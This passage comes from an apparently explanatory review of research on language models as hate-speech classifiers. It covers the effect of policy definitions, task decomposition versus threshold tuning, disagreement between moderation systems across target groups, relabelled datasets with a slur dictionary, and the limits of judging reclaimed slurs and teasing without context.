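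The definitions changed up to 28% of a model's answers, so the models weren't simply ignoring them. For SemIf with a four-billion-parameter model, adding the Dynamic definition corrected the answers on 7% of the texts and introduced errors on 14%. The same tool gained 10 points on HateXplain, where the definition included a warning that offensive language isn't automatically hate. So a definition can help a model separate offensive language from hate, at least if the model is weak and flags too much without one.

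More explicit wording seems to have helped little. Paschalides and colleagues also wrote a general definition which specified that "profanity, general insults, and criticism of conduct or ideas alone are not hate". On the three-way HateXplain task, every decision model scored within 2.1 points of its score under Davidson and colleagues' definition. Melis and colleagues tried an exception for personal attacks, but it did not clearly improve results either.

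Splitting the definition into questions about targeting and abuse also had mixed results. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, it significantly improved performance in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Neither commercial model improved significantly. Both conditions used the same policy text, so this is a fairer test of splitting than the xList-Hate comparison, and its results are less encouraging.

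The split into separate questions did help one very weak model. SemIf with a two-billion-parameter model had labelled almost every MHS comment as hate. The separate questions removed 1,255 false alarms, and in 96% of these the model labelled the comment as abusive but not directed at anyone's identity. Its F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.58, which is still poor.

Part of such a gain can come from making the model less likely to answer "hate". To check this, Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled texts to choose a better threshold for three other models, then compared the results with those from asking separate questions. Asking the questions did significantly better than adjusting the threshold in one of nine cases and significantly worse in three. A platform with time to label 200 of its own posts might therefore gain more from adjusting the threshold than from rewriting its policy as a checklist.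 The separate answers can still help a moderator see why the system reached its decision.

These results don't rule out that the strongest models benefit from definitions. Paschalides and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Luna without a definition, and they ran both with reasoning switched off. A model that works through a policy before answering might follow it better.

### Disagreement between systems

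If two models apply the same rule differently, a platform's choice of supplier partly determines its policy. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They built almost a million hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. They added about 380,000 positive and neutral sentences.

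The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For the same sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2.

Some of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in scale. OpenAI's service seems to flag a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so both would probably flag a text that OpenAI scores at 0.42 and Mistral at 0.94. Fasching and Lelkes also measured hate with Perspective's toxicity score instead of its identity attack score.

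The systems also disagreed about what counts as hate. Scores varied most for groups defined by education or interests, which many definitions leave out, and least for sexual orientation. They also differed sharply on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". With slurs for Black people, average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00 from Claude and between 0.02 and 0.14 from OpenAI's service. Apparently, Claude treated the slur as hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence, and OpenAI's service gave more weight to the praise.

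A written policy could list the protected groups and specify whether a slur counts on its own. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition because they wanted to see what each model classifies as hate speech by default. Their results are a good reason to supply a policy, but they can't show how much disagreement would remain with one. The models they tested are also about two years old.

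### When the labels contradict the definition

A model can follow a definition correctly and still be marked wrong because the people who labelled the test data did not follow it. In the datasets they relabelled, Liartis and colleagues found insults and profanity labelled as hate, and many English texts labelled harmless that were clearly derogatory towards a group under the United Nations' definition.

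Eighteen people who work on online safety and digital rights relabelled the texts, with three assigned to each. Under the definition, a slur counts even when the speaker isn't attacking a member of the group, as when a gamer shouts a homophobic slur at a heterosexual opponent or someone tells a friend not to be "such a sissy".

Claude Sonnet 3.7 then classified the texts using instructions based on the same definition. On the English texts, it had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.76. When Liartis and colleagues added a dictionary explaining the hostile and harmless meanings of 3,904 derogatory terms, recall rose to 0.89 and precision barely fell. With the dictionary, F1 was 0.90 in English, 0.93 in French and 0.83 in Greek. The Greek score was lower because Claude flagged too many harmless texts.

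By comparison, GPT-6 Sol's precision and recall on HateXplain imply an F1 of 0.70 for hate, although it is a much newer model. The most likely reason is that Claude and the annotators worked from the same definition, while nobody outside the HateXplain project knows exactly what its labellers were told. The texts also differ. Liartis and colleagues chose a roughly even mix of hateful and harmless tweets and dropped those on which the three annotators gave three different answers. Such a mix is much easier to classify than a random day's tweets, on which even GPT-5.1 had very low precision.

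A policy instruction to flag slurs helps only if the model recognises them. The dictionary evidently helped because it explained some slurs that Claude had missed.

### What the policy can't supply

Liartis and colleagues instructed their models to allow for reclaimed slurs, but the tweets came without any information about who wrote them. The researchers argue that tone, phrasing and explicit references are often enough to tell reclaimed uses from hostile ones. That may be true of "My wife and I are proud old d*kes", but it can't be true of posts that a member of the group and an outsider would word identically.

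Whether an insult is abusive can also depend on the relationship between the sender and the recipient. "Dan, you are a useless a***hole" may be bullying in a comment from a stranger and a joke in a message from an old friend. A policy can state that friendly teasing is allowed, but a model given only the sentence lacks the information to apply that exception reliably.

The surrounding conversation can fill some of this gap. Llama Guard's prompt, for example, can include a whole conversation, though the model judges only the last message. A moderator could show a model what Dan had written just before the insult in the same way. Paschalides and colleagues, Girón and colleagues, and Fasching and Lelkes all tested their models on isolated texts, so their results may overstate the error rate of a system that can see the conversation. They may also understate it, because a longer exchange gives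 the model more chances to confuse who is insulting whom.
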